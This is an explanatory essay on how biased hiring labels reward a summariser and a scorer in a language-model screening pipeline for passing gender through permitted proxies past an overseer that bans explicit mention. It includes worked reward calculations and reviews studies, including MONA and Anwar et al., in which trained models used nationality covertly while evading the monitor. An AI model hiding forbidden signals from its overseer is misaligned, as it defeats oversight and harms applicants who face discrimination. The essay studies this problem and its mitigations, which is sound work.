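# How biased hiring labels reward language models for passing on protected attributes

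## The screening task and its four parts

Automated screening, the use of software to sort job applications before a person reads them, is already common. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, cite a 2021 survey of employers in the US, the UK and Germany in which 94% of respondents used some automated tool to filter or rank candidates. Bommasani and Bana (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4 million applications processed by a single vendor's algorithms. Language models, programs that learn to read and write from large amounts of text, have begun to do some of this work. The screening framework *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) gives a language model a list of criteria, a few labelled example résumés and a new résumé to score.

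Screening systems often learn from recruiters' past decisions. If those recruiters favoured men, a model can predict their decisions better when it can tell men from women. Yet gender is a protected attribute, meaning a trait that must not decide the outcome, so employers have reason to keep it out of the text. Some experiments combine these two pressures in one task. One language model summarises an application, a second model rates the candidate from the summary, and an overseer penalises any summary that mentions gender. The experiments test whether training leads the first model to convey gender in its summaries anyway, without being asked to.

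### One application, from file to rating

In an invented case, Maria Keller applied to an insurance company for a job as a data analyst, and the company still has her file. Her résumé lists six years of experience, good SQL and Python, a claims report she rebuilt, fourteen months away from work after the birth of a child, and a post as treasurer of a women's football club.

The first model, the summariser, reads all of this and writes four lines. They cover the six years, the programming skills, the claims report, "a fourteen-month career break" and "treasurer of a local football club". The overseer checks the lines for a name, a gendered pronoun, a title or a word like "women's", finds none and imposes no penalty. The second model, the scorer, reads only the four lines, not the résumé, and gives Keller 70 out of 100.

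The training program then looks up the company's decision. A recruiter rejected Keller, which counts as 0, so a rating of 70 is far off and the two models earn little reward. The next candidate, Martin Brandt, has the same skills and experience, but the same recruiter invited him to an interview, which counts as 100. If the archive contains many such pairs, the candidate's gender helps predict the decision, and a scorer that could infer gender would earn more.

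| Part | What it sees | What earns it reward |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser (the sender) | The whole application | An accurate rating by the scorer, less a penalty if the overseer finds forbidden content |
| Scorer (the receiver) | The summary only | A rating close to the label |
| Overseer | The summary | Nothing: it is a fixed rule or model that imposes the penalty |
| Labels | Nothing: they are records of decisions by people who saw the whole application | Nothing: they set the standard for everyone else's reward |

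The recruiter who assigned the label had read Keller's name, but the scorer has to reproduce the recruiter's decision without the name. The overseer has access to neither the label nor the rating, so it cannot detect that Keller and Brandt get different results.

The order of the steps matters too. The screening system in *AI Hiring with LLMs* (2025) also divides the work among several models, but its summariser runs after the evaluator and writes feedback from existing scores, so the summary cannot affect them. In the task with Keller's file, the summary is the scorer's only source of information about her.

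### Where biased labels come from

An employer would presumably rather predict who will do the job well than who will please a recruiter, but data on job performance are scarce. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) point out in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* that "success" in a role is ambiguous, and that employers typically observe it only for the people they hired. Someone also has to turn success into a number. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) uses the example of police recruitment. Some officers are good at making arrests and others at building rapport with the community, so whoever builds the algorithm must choose which to predict.

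A firm can have performance data on very few of its applicants. Li and colleagues studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company between January 2016 and April 2019. The company rejected 95% of applicants at the first reading of the résumé, and 90% of its interviews ended without a hire, so roughly one application in 200 led to a worker whose performance anyone could measure. Statisticians call this a "selective labels" problem, because a human decision determines which outcomes become visible.

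Li and colleagues describe several ways developers work around the gap. Some train on the recruiter's decision to interview, which exists for every applicant. Others predict who gets hired and enter a zero for everyone who never had an interview, treating the recruiter's rejection as proof that the candidate was weak. Li and colleagues avoided both methods because, they argue, these confuse the decision with the quality of the decision. They trained only on applicants who had reached an interview, but their labels still depended on managers' discretion. They add that performance reviews would not have solved this, since reviewers can also be biased.

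The recruiter's decision was a poor stand-in at this firm. Among interviewed candidates, Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between how likely a recruiter was to select someone and whether the firm eventually hired that person. A label is biased when it depends on the protected attribute even among equally qualified candidates, and a poor label isn't necessarily biased. For example, a hurried recruiter who misjudges men and women equally often adds noise to the labels, but inferring gender would not help a model predict that noise.

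Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, express this as a single number, the flip factor:

f = Pr(recorded label is negative | true label is positive, candidate belongs to the disadvantaged group)

When f = 0, the record is accurate for that group, and when f = 0.2, the training data lists one in five of its qualified members as rejected.

Such a bias is hard to identify from a finished model because, according to Isley and colleagues, omitted variable bias often looks the same as label bias in practice. Suppose that women apply with more of some useful experience, such as public service, and that the model's representation of the résumé fails to capture it. The model will then use signs of gender as a substitute for the missing experience, and will treat otherwise identical men and women differently even if every label is fair. Isley and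 colleagues offer this as another explanation for the best-known example, an internal hiring tool at Amazon that marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The tool's behavior is usually attributed to prejudice in old decisions, but because omitted variable bias could also explain it, the case is weaker evidence about labels than its fame suggests.

One also cannot assume which groups will lose. When Li and colleagues trained a conventional model on their firm's hiring outcomes, it cut the share of Black and Hispanic candidates among those selected for interview from 9.4% to 4.2%, but raised the share of women from 34% to 41%.

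### Why an overseer forbids the word

The ban on mentioning gender has a legal rationale. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways a candidate can challenge a selection procedure in the United States. Disparate treatment means explicitly treating candidates differently because of a category that the Civil Rights Act protects. Disparate impact concerns results, and as a rule of thumb, an employer is at risk if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer can still defend the procedure as valid and necessary for the business. In an example from *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2024), a firm hires 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), so the ratio is one half, well under the threshold.

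A stored summary that began "female candidate" would count against the employer in a disparate-treatment case. An overseer can easily prevent that wording, but doing so does nothing to prevent adverse impact under the four-fifths rule. Screening algorithms already carry this second risk. In Bommasani and Bana's data, 25.87% of applications from Black candidates went to positions whose screening results had an adverse impact on Black candidates by US standards.

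The overseer's rule is a version of "fairness through unawareness", an older idea that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) define formally in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A procedure is fair in this sense as long as it does not explicitly use the protected attribute, A. Any rule that computes the prediction, Ŷ, only from X, everything else in the file, will therefore pass.

The standard objection is that X may contain A in another form. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call leaving out A "fairness through blindness" and argue that deleting a field from a profile hardly helps when months of online activity point to the same fact. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call the idea ineffective because of "redundant encodings", ways of predicting the protected attribute from other features. A permitted feature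 that correlates with the attribute is a proxy for it. Mujtaba and Mahapatra give an example from hiring, a women's coding bootcamp in the job history. Keller's career break could also be a proxy if women in the archive have more such breaks than men. Studies of real résumés find gender in far less obvious places.

Unawareness can even create unfairness. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, a car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that considers only the colour of the car will charge this group too much. If it also includes race in a linear model, the model can separate the preference for red linked to race from the one linked to aggressive driving, and the overcharge disappears.

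That repair works because the accident records are accurate. With biased hiring labels it would backfire, because a model with access to gender could reproduce the recruiter's preference. A model without access to gender can still use the proxies. Ceccon and colleagues tested the combination of proxies and label bias on five tabular and two medical-imaging datasets. They flipped labels against the disadvantaged group in the training data, varied the strength of the proxies, and measured the results on test data with the original labels. The combination could do far more harm than leaving members of the group out of the training data, a problem that gets more attention.

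*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) notes arguments for the idea in certain settings. It does stop a model from using the attribute directly, which is a real but narrow gain.

### Mention, leak and use

The overseer checks whether a summary mentions gender, while an employer presumably cares whether gender affects the rating. A third question, which falls between these two, is whether a reader could infer gender from the summary. Arguments about fair screening go wrong when they confuse these questions.

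A text mentions an attribute when its wording names it, and a list of forbidden terms will catch most mentions. A text leaks the attribute when a reader can infer it from the text better than chance, whether or not anyone intended that. How much leaks depends on the reader. Someone who sees only Keller's summary may make nothing of the career break, while a classifier that has processed thousands of summaries may guess her gender fairly well from the break and a few turns of phrase. Recoverability is how well a given reader or classifier can infer the attribute. The attribute is used when it, or a proxy for it, changes the decision.

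Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, separate these using the example of a bank that grants home loans. If the bank consults the applicant's race, it uses race explicitly. If it lends in mostly white zip codes and refuses in mostly Black ones, it uses race through a proxy. If it instead lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black zip code, and refuses in two others with the same makeup, anyone who knows the zip code can still guess the applicant's race, but the decision no longer depends on race. The zip code then leaks information about race that the bank does not use.

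Their last bank hides its discrimination better. It lends in the white zip codes and also to people elsewhere who have shown little interest in a loan and would probably decline one. Its approvals are no longer associated with race, but a step in its calculation still sorts applicants by race. An auditor who saw only the approvals could not easily tell this bank from the harmless one.

For Datta and colleagues, proxy use requires both a strong association with the protected class and a causal influence on the output. A variable has influence if changing it, with the other inputs held fixed, can change the result. The association must also run both ways, so that the proxy predicts the class and the class predicts the proxy. This is stricter than the definition of a leak. They require it because almost any protected class can be predicted from enough input features, so a ban on one-way prediction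 would rule out most machine-learning models. By the same reasoning, a leak in a summary is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since most honest summaries of a working life will probably leak something.

In Keller's case all the combinations are possible. A summary that says "women's football club" mentions her gender, but if the rating stays the same when the word "women's" is removed, the scorer has not used it. A summary with only the career break doesn't mention her gender but may leak a good deal about it. If the scorer marks her down for the break, it could be using the break as a sign of gender or of rusty skills, and those call for different responses. Datta and colleagues' method finds the proxy and its influence, and a person then decides whether a business need excuses it.

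The usual way to test for use of a protected attribute is a swap test, which compares decisions on applications that differ only in signs of that attribute. In a well-known early swap test, described by Isley and colleagues, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers applications that were identical except for the name. Applications with names suggesting a Black applicant received significantly fewer callbacks.

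### An instruction to hide, and a reward for hiding

Some discrimination by proxy is deliberate. Mujtaba and Mahapatra call it "masking" when prejudiced developers or employers choose data or features so that a model reproduces their prejudices. The bank that pads its approvals with uninterested customers does something similar. One could build the screening task this way too, by prompting the summariser to convey gender without stating it.

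The task with Keller's file contains no such prompt. The summariser's instructions might ask for a short, useful summary and forbid any reference to gender. During training, the model produces many summaries, and the training program calculates a reward for each and adjusts the model to use higher-reward wording more often. Suppose half the drafts about candidates like Keller include the career break. If those drafts lead to ratings closer to the recruiter's rejections, later summaries will include the break more often. This requires no concept of gender in the training procedure, or perhaps even in the model. Dwork and colleagues made the general point that redundant encodings can have a discriminatory effect without anyone recognising them for what they are.

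An investigator should therefore look beyond the prompts, which contain only the ban and no order to discriminate. If the same prompts were used with a pair of models trained on fair labels, the pair would get no extra reward for passing gender along, unless gender stood in for a job-relevant fact that the summary had left out.

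## Why the reward favours a leak: a worked example

An example with round numbers shows how much reward a summariser and a scorer can gain by passing gender along when the labels are biased. The same bias can create a clear incentive to do this under one formula for converting ratings into reward and none under another.

### Four hundred applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for jobs like Keller's: 100 qualified men, 100 qualified women, 100 unqualified men and 100 unqualified women. Gender and qualification are therefore unrelated. The recruiter accepts all the qualified men, rejects all the unqualified candidates, and rejects each qualified woman with probability v.

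This example is a simple case of the labelling-bias model in Blum and Stangl (2019). *Recovering from Biased Data* includes the example of a résumé-scoring system that learns from a biased hiring manager's past scores. In the full model, each person's true label agrees with the best available rule for their group, except for random errors at a rate η. Bias then turns each positive label in the disadvantaged group into a negative one with probability v and leaves all other labels unchanged, so v is the same as the flip factor f. For the 400 applicants, η = 0, so any mismatch between qualification and label comes from the recruiter.

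Blum and Stangl let their decision rules use group membership, or else assume the data is rich enough to infer it. The scorer in the screening task sees only the summary, so it can't apply a separate rule to women unless the summary reveals their gender.

When v = 0.6, the recruiter rejects 60 of the 100 qualified women and accepts 40, which makes 140 acceptances among the 200 qualified candidates.

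If the summaries reliably convey qualification and nothing about gender, the scorer does best by accepting every qualified candidate, which matches the recruiter's decision in 140 cases out of 200. It also matches the recruiter on all 200 unqualified candidates, so its accuracy is 340 out of 400, or 85%. If the summaries also convey gender, the scorer does best by accepting the qualified men and rejecting the qualified women. Rejecting the women matches 60 decisions out of 100, which raises its accuracy to 360 out of 400, or 90%.

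The scorer with gender gains its extra five points by agreeing with the recruiter more often, not by judging candidates better. Measured against who is actually qualified, the scorer without gender makes no mistakes, while the scorer with gender rejects 100 qualified women and is right only 75% of the time. It is even harsher than the recruiter, who accepted 40 of those women. Blum and Stangl describe the general case, in which once more than half of a group's qualified members are rejected, the most accurate rule on the biased data is to reject all of them.

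### The same gain in ratings

Dividing the rating from Keller's scorer by 100 gives a probability p that the recruiter will accept the candidate. The training program can then compare p with the label y, which is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject".

One common measure is squared error, the average of (y − p)². The best p for any set of candidates is the share of them whom the recruiter accepts. For qualified candidates of unknown gender this is 0.7, or a rating of 70, which is the rating Keller received. A scorer that sees gender would give Keller 40 and Brandt 100. Keller's squared error would fall from 0.49 to 0.16 and Brandt's from 0.09 to zero. The 40 qualified women whom the recruiter accepted would get ratings that fit worse than before, but the average improves:

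- qualification only: ½ × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.105
- qualification and gender: ¼ × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.060

Another measure is log loss, −log₂ of the probability that the scorer gave to the recruiter's actual decision. It punishes confident mistakes heavily. If the scorer reports the right probability p for a set of candidates, its average log loss on them equals their entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

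H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Without gender, the average uncertainty over all applicants is ½ × H(0.7) ≈ 0.441 bits. With gender, it is ¼ × H(0.4) ≈ 0.243 bits, because only the qualified women's labels remain uncertain.

The difference, about 0.198 bits, is the conditional mutual information between the label Y and gender G, given qualification Q:

I(Y;G|Q) = H(Y|Q) − H(Y|Q,G)

H(Y|Q) is the uncertainty about the recruiter's decision left after learning the candidate's qualification, and H(Y|Q,G) is the uncertainty left after learning gender too. The difference, I(Y;G|Q), is zero exactly when the label is independent of gender among equally qualified candidates. A biased label, in the sense defined earlier, is therefore one for which I(Y;G|Q) is greater than zero.

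Mutual information is arguably the natural measure of what side information is worth. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) define that worth as the drop in the lowest expected loss when the information becomes available. They also require that side information not become more valuable when the outcome is condensed without losing anything the side information bears on. For outcomes with three or more possible values, they prove that mutual information is the only such measure that meets this requirement, up to a scale factor. But a hiring decision has two possible values, and in that case their theorem allows a whole family of measures. The incentive is therefore 0.198 bits under log loss, and a different reward will create an incentive of a different size.

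### A bias that accuracy does not register

Suppose the recruiter is less prejudiced and v = 0.4. The recruiter now accepts 60 of the 100 qualified women, so "accept" is the best verdict on a qualified candidate of either gender. Knowing the candidate's gender doesn't change any verdict, and accuracy is 90% with or without it.

| | v = 0.6, qualification only | v = 0.6, gender too | v = 0.4, qualification only | v = 0.4, gender too |
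|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 85% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Squared error (lower is better) | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Log loss in bits (lower is better) | 0.441 | 0.243 | 0.361 | 0.243 |

Squared error and log loss still improve at v = 0.4, because a scorer with access to gender can lower its rating for qualified women from 80 to 60 and raise it for qualified men from 80 to 100. In this example, squared error improves by v²/8, which is positive for any bias, however slight. Accuracy doesn't improve until v exceeds 0.5, after which it improves by (2v − 1)/4.

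The two-valued case in Jiao and colleagues' theorem explains the difference. Each measure in their family uses a convex function of the probability of acceptance, meaning one that never bends downwards. The value of a piece of information is how much it raises this function on average. For squared error and log loss the function curves everywhere, so any information that shifts the probability has some value. For accuracy the function is two straight lines that meet at one half, so information has value only if it can move the probability across that point. Learning that a qualified candidate is a woman moves the probability across one half when v = 0.6, from 0.7 to 0.4, but not when v = 0.4, where it moves from 0.8 to 0.6.

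Squared error and log loss are both proper losses, meaning that a forecaster who believes the probability is p can do no better than report p (van Rooyen, 2025, *On Experiments*). Such losses are popular with good reason, since they make ratings informative, but the same property makes them sensitive to every trace of a recruiter's bias.

An employer who rewards accuracy and ignores small differences faces two problems. The first is that values of v below 0.5 are safe only if qualification determines the true label perfectly. With an error rate of η = 0.2, only 80 of 100 women who meet the standard have a true label of "accept". At v = 0.4, the recruiter turns 32 of these into rejections. That leaves 48 acceptances and 52 rejections, so a scorer that sees gender will reject all 100.

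The other problem is that rewarding accuracy can exaggerate a gap between groups even when it gives the model no reason to infer gender. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey et al., 2022) gives the example of a model that uses applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Of the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics, and the proportions are reversed for women. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%, so the pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher for men. The most accurate model predicts that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails, which widens the gap to 60 points. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, which keeps the gap at 1.2 points. Knowing gender would help neither model, because gender affects the result only through the degree, which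 the model already has.

### A signal that is right four times in five

A summary rarely reveals a candidate's gender with certainty. Suppose v is 0.6 again, and the summaries contain some permitted detail that matches the candidate's gender 80% of the time. The recruiter then accepts 88% of qualified candidates whose summaries point to a man and 52% of those whose summaries point to a woman. Both figures are above one half, so the most accurate scorer still accepts every qualified candidate, and accuracy stays at 85%. The detail would have to match gender more than five times in six before the most accurate scorer rejected qualified candidates whose summaries point to a woman.

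With ratings, even a partial signal improves the score. The best ratings for qualified candidates are now 88 or 52, depending on the signal, instead of 70 for all. Squared error falls from 0.105 to about 0.089, and log loss falls from 0.441 to about 0.382 bits. A training program that rewards ratings will therefore favour a slightly more revealing summary over a slightly less revealing one, starting from summaries that reveal gender no better than chance. Finding out how recoverable gender becomes as the bias in the labels grows would require real text.

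An ordinary fact on a résumé can be such a signal. In another of Ashurst and colleagues' examples, human reviewers value maths and statistics degrees equally and start from a score of 5 for both, but then unfairly add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians, and women make up 80% of the statisticians. A model that learns from these scores and sees only the degree will do best by predicting 5.6 for mathematicians and 4.4 for statisticians. A degree is an unobjectionable detail to include in a summary, and it is the model's only information about gender, yet the model still learns part of the reviewers' preference for men as a preference for maths.

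The model marks down everyone with a statistics degree, including the men, even though the degree is an equally good qualification. An auditor could easily mistake this outcome for progress, because the average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points in the reviewers' scores to 0.72 in the model's.

### Adding the overseer's penalty

So far the overseer has played no part. Let the reward be accuracy minus 0.2 whenever a summary states the candidate's gender, and keep v at 0.6. Three kinds of summary are worth comparing:

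| What the summaries convey | Accuracy | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification only | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Qualification, and gender in plain words | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Qualification, and a permitted detail that gives gender away completely | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Without an overseer, plain words and the permitted detail would both earn 0.90, and the pair would have no reason to prefer one over the other. The penalty makes plain words earn less than silence, as the employer intended, but the permitted detail still earns the most. A heavier penalty would not help. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 would lower the reward for plain words to −0.10 and leave the other two rewards unchanged.

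A penalty that is too light may not even stop the summaries from stating gender outright. In the comparison, every summary states the gender, but the pair could state it only for qualified women and let the scorer treat every other qualified candidate as a man. The penalty would then apply to a quarter of the summaries, lowering the average reward by 0.05 to 0.85, the same as for silence about gender. If the labels were any more biased, this selective policy would score higher than silence.

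This example assumes that a permitted detail gives gender away completely, which is an idealisation. The 80% signal would earn 0.85 under this reward, no more than silence. If the reward were one minus the squared error, however, the 80% signal would earn more than silence, about 0.911 compared with 0.895.

The reward favours information about the recruiter's decision, and gender matters only because it helps predict that decision. The summariser could apply the recruiter's preference by describing qualified women the same way as unqualified candidates. Accuracy would still be 0.90, since the scorer would accept the qualified men and reject everyone else. Two out of three candidates with unfavourable summaries would be women, so a reader couldn't tell any one candidate's gender for certain. A test that tries to recover gender from the summaries could therefore underestimate how much gender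 has affected them.

Something like this may have happened in an experiment by Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They trained a language model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each loan from the summary alone. They based the labels on nationality and penalised any explicit mention of it. The only legitimate rule, whether income exceeded expenses, matched the labels 70% of the time, but the trained model's decisions matched them about 90% of the time. When asked to infer nationality from the summaries, neither the trained model nor the original model did so to any useful degree, though both could predict the loan decision from them with 88% accuracy. The result might partly reflect the prompts, since the researchers could measure only what the models managed to extract.

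### What the incentive depends on

The incentive exists only if five conditions hold. For the example with v = 0.6 and accuracy as the reward, the table shows what happens when one of them fails.

| Condition | If it fails |
|---|---|
| The label depends on gender among equally qualified candidates | v is 0, qualification predicts every decision, and silence already earns 1.00 |
| The summariser can infer gender from the application | The summariser has nothing to pass on, and the best possible reward is 0.85 |
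| The scorer can adapt to what the summariser writes | The scorer treats all qualified candidates alike and earns 0.85, whatever details the summary contains |
| The summariser's reward depends on how well the scorer matches the label | The scorer could still reach 0.90, but the summariser would earn nothing extra for helping |
| The penalty falls on mention, not on recoverability | The revealing detail costs 0.20 as well, its reward drops to 0.70, and silence wins |

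The condition on the labels assumes that the summary conveys qualification perfectly. If it does not, gender can improve predictions even when the labels are fair. Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course, where a model predicts who will pass the final test from the result of an earlier one. The final test is fair, but the earlier one fails 10% of high-aptitude women and no high-aptitude men. Failing the earlier test is therefore weaker evidence against a woman than against a man, and a model given her gender should raise her predicted chance of passing the final test from about 0.10 to 0.14. A summariser that leaked gender here would mostly help women, although the predicted chance for women who passed the earlier test would fall slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903.

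Ashurst and colleagues also prove a result that points to an unstated assumption in the table, that the scorer does not already have the candidate's gender. If it did, it would reach 0.90 without help, and a leak would not increase the reward.

A summary can't reveal more about an applicant's gender than the application does, so removing every trace of gender from the application would solve the problem. Removing only the name and pronouns might not, because the summariser may still guess gender from what remains, and passing on that guess can increase its reward when the reward depends on ratings.

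The scorer must be able to use what the summary contains. Under Anwar and colleagues' definition of information, a message is informative only insofar as a given class of readers can use it to make better decisions. In their example, a message in French is uninformative to readers who know only English. But if a scorer's scores already depend on the detail in question, it doesn't need to learn anything new during training to use that detail. Fixing the scorer in advance therefore protects against a leak only if its scores don't already depend on the leaked detail.

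The best evidence on the summariser's reward comes from *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that introduced the loan task Anwar and colleagues later adapted. A single model rewrites the application without the nationality, then decides from the rewritten text. The correct decision agreed with the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and with nationality 100% of the time, so the incentive to leak nationality was much larger than the five points in the worked example. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the reward for the final decision also shapes the summary, the model scored higher than it could have by using only the permitted facts. Its performance dropped sharply in a swap test on nationality, which shows that its decisions relied on nationality.

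The comparison method trained each step only on its own immediate reward, so the reward for the summary step came only from the overseer. With the same overseer and the same biased labels, the model scored about as well as the permitted facts allow, and swapping the nationality made no difference. Removing the later decision's influence on the summary removed the leak, which is close to a direct test of the fourth row of the table.

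In a further version, however, Farquhar and colleagues made the approval of a summary depend on the decision that a frozen model reached after reading it. Nationality again affected the decisions, because the summariser learned to exploit something that the frozen model already responded to. The frozen reader and step-by-step training did not prevent this while the summariser's reward still depended on the outcome.

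It is easier to write an equation that penalises recoverability instead of mention than to build an overseer that does. Farquhar and colleagues used a language model as the overseer and told it to penalise any discussion of nationality, even an implicit one. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning still used nationality while reducing its penalties to almost nothing (below 0.002 on a scale up to 1). In practice, an overseer penalises only what it can detect, even if its instructions cover more. An overseer that did detect every trace of gender would also penalise honest summaries, such as one that mentions Keller's career break.

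### From incentive to behaviour

The reward can favour a leak that the model never learns to produce. The model learns a behaviour in training only if it sometimes produces it by chance and the reward then rises enough to stand out from random variation. If no draft contains the revealing detail, the reward of 0.90 for including it has no effect on training.

There is also a coordination problem, because including a detail in the summary brings no reward until the scorer responds to it, and training won't teach the scorer to respond until the detail carries information. Correlations already present in the applications can start the process. If some drafts include career breaks anyway, the scorer can begin to learn from them, and the summariser's reward for including them then rises. This is easier under squared error, which gives a little reward for each small step. Under accuracy, a signal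 that is right less than five times in six brings no reward, so training would have to find a good one by chance.

A model's behaviour can differ sharply from what its reward favours. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the sign of the overseer's score, so the model earned a bonus for mentioning nationality. In the worked example, a bonus of 0.2 would raise the reward for stating nationality in plain words to 1.10, well above every other option. Yet the trained model still used nationality without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, which limited what it tried. If so, earlier training, not the penalty, kept explicit mentions of nationality out of the summaries in this task, while the biased labels made nationality worth conveying.

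The same incentive can lead to different results in different experiments. Farquhar and colleagues report that their model first learned a strategy that needed little coordination between the two steps, and only later in training found a better one that depended on coordination. Anwar and colleagues saw only the first strategy in their version, which used a smaller model, and attribute this to differences in model capability and training stability. They also describe training their model towards a particular style of summary, so their run is weaker evidence about what a model would find without help. The reward alone cannot show whether the later strategy is a hidden code, which requires a comparison between readers.

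Anwar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mathew and colleagues (2024) in which language models trained against an overseer learned to communicate covertly with each other.

Farquhar and colleagues caution that their step-by-step method removes the reward for a leak but does not guarantee that the model won't leak. Even without a reward for doing so, a summariser may include career breaks because the texts it learned from did, and a scorer may mark them down for the same reason.

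## Gender in 709,000 résumés after the obvious words were removed

The amount of gender information a summariser can pass on by accident depends on how much the applications contain. *Degendering Resumes for Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measured this in 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms. The firms' hiring records also included each applicant's self-reported gender, the job posting and whether the applicant received a callback.

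Parasurama and Sedoc defined gendered information as anything that predicts an applicant's gender. They trained classifiers to guess gender from résumé text, then tested them on résumés the classifiers had not seen. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

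Men and women often do different jobs, so a classifier could predict gender well from occupation alone. To limit this, Parasurama and Sedoc paired each man's résumé, where they could, with a woman's that had the same degree and field of study, similar skills, and a length of experience within two years of his. To compare skills, they turned each résumé's job titles, skills and job-related keywords into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and required a similarity of at least 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. This left 348,000 résumés, half from men and half from women.

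### Names, gendered words and hobbies

The first classifier ignored word order. It gave a word more weight the more often it appeared in a résumé, and less weight the more common it was in other résumés. Parasurama and Sedoc retrained it after each removal, then gave the stripped text to BigBird, a language model that reads words in context and is designed for long documents.

| Removed from the text | Classifier | AUC | AUC among applicants for the same job |
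|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (unmatched résumés) | Word weights | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Nothing (matched résumés) | Word weights | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word weights | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus 29 gendered words | Word weights | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| The same, plus hobbies | Word weights | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| The same, plus hobbies | BigBird | 0.82 | 0.80 |

Matching lowered the simple classifier's AUC by only 0.03, so broad differences in experience, education and skills explain little of its success. Removing names and links lowered it the most, by 0.07. On the fully stripped text, BigBird's AUC was 0.07 higher than the simple classifier's. Parasurama later said in an interview, Emory Goizueta Business School's *Should We Permit AI to Determine Gender and Race from Resumes?*, that removing names "does very little". That claim seems too strong for the simple classifier but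 plausible for a better one.

If the classifier's scores for men and for women followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.82 would mean that it guessed the gender of about 74% of the matched applicants correctly, not 82%.

### The words that gave gender away

Some of BigBird's most predictive words were obviously gendered. The list of 29 gendered words to remove included "he", "him", "her", "mother" and "father" but omitted "his", "mom" and "brother", which were all among the top twenty words for their gender. An overseer with a fuller list would have caught them, so BigBird's AUC of 0.82 partly reflects these omissions. The effect is probably small, because the AUC fell only to 0.81 when Parasurama and Sedoc removed the 100 most predictive features, which should include these words.

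A list for German would also have to cover job titles with male and female forms, such as *Kaufmann* and *Kauffrau*. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), which examines résumés written by language models, neutralises such pairs before measuring what gender information remains.

Other words came from ordinary facts about applicants. "Eagle", "scout" and "forklift" pointed to men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", the name of a women's college, pointed to women. "Hopper" and "Grace" were the top two words for women, presumably because of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a conference for women in computing. "Married" pointed to men, though Parasurama told the interviewer that in most contexts an algorithm would probably treat it as feminine. Parasurama and Sedoc (2022) add in a one-page abstract, *Gendered Language in Resumes and its Implications for Algorithmic Bias in Hiring*, that much of what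 predicts gender is not masculine or feminine in the usual sense. "Safely" was the top adverb for men and "early" was the top adverb for women, and a person compiling a list of forbidden words would be unlikely to think of either.

Removing hobbies barely changed the AUC, even though *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) found that hobbies and activities were the main clues to gender for current language models, which recovered it with F1 scores of 0.911 to 0.980. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's guesses for a group that are right with the share of the group's members it finds; 1 is perfect.) But Tan and colleagues planted the clues in otherwise identical artificial résumés, and chose stereotypes such as baking for women and building computers for men. In a real résumé, gender is spread over the whole text, so a classifier that loses the hobbies can use other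 clues. The removal was also imperfect, since it relied on Wikipedia's list of hobbies and left "ballet" in place.

Yang, Njoto and colleagues (2022) provide an independent check outside the IT industry in *Professional Presentation and Projected Power*. They asked working Americans to copy text from their CVs and kept 1,789 of the results, from 16 occupations. They trained classifiers on several versions of the text, including one without named people, places or organisations. With equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the best classifiers still reached an F1 of 0.66, averaged over the two genders, compared with 0.48 for random guessing. Removing only names and pronouns made almost no difference to the simpler classifiers, but that is weak evidence because the participants had already been told to leave their names out.

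Even after controlling for occupation and CV length, Yang and colleagues also found that women used more verbs that imply little power, such as "assist" and "serve". This could be a matter of style, or the verbs could be accurate, since women tended to hold lower-ranking jobs within an occupation. A summariser can replace a stylistic habit without losing information, but if it changed an accurate "assisted" to "led" to hide the candidate's gender, it would misreport her experience.

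### Removing 40,000 features

Parasurama and Sedoc next tried to remove the features BigBird relied on. They used SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word shifts a classifier's prediction, to rank features by how well they predicted gender. They then deleted more and more of the highest-ranking features from the test résumés.

| Features removed | Gender AUC |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 5,000 | 0.76 |
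| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 30,000 | 0.60 |
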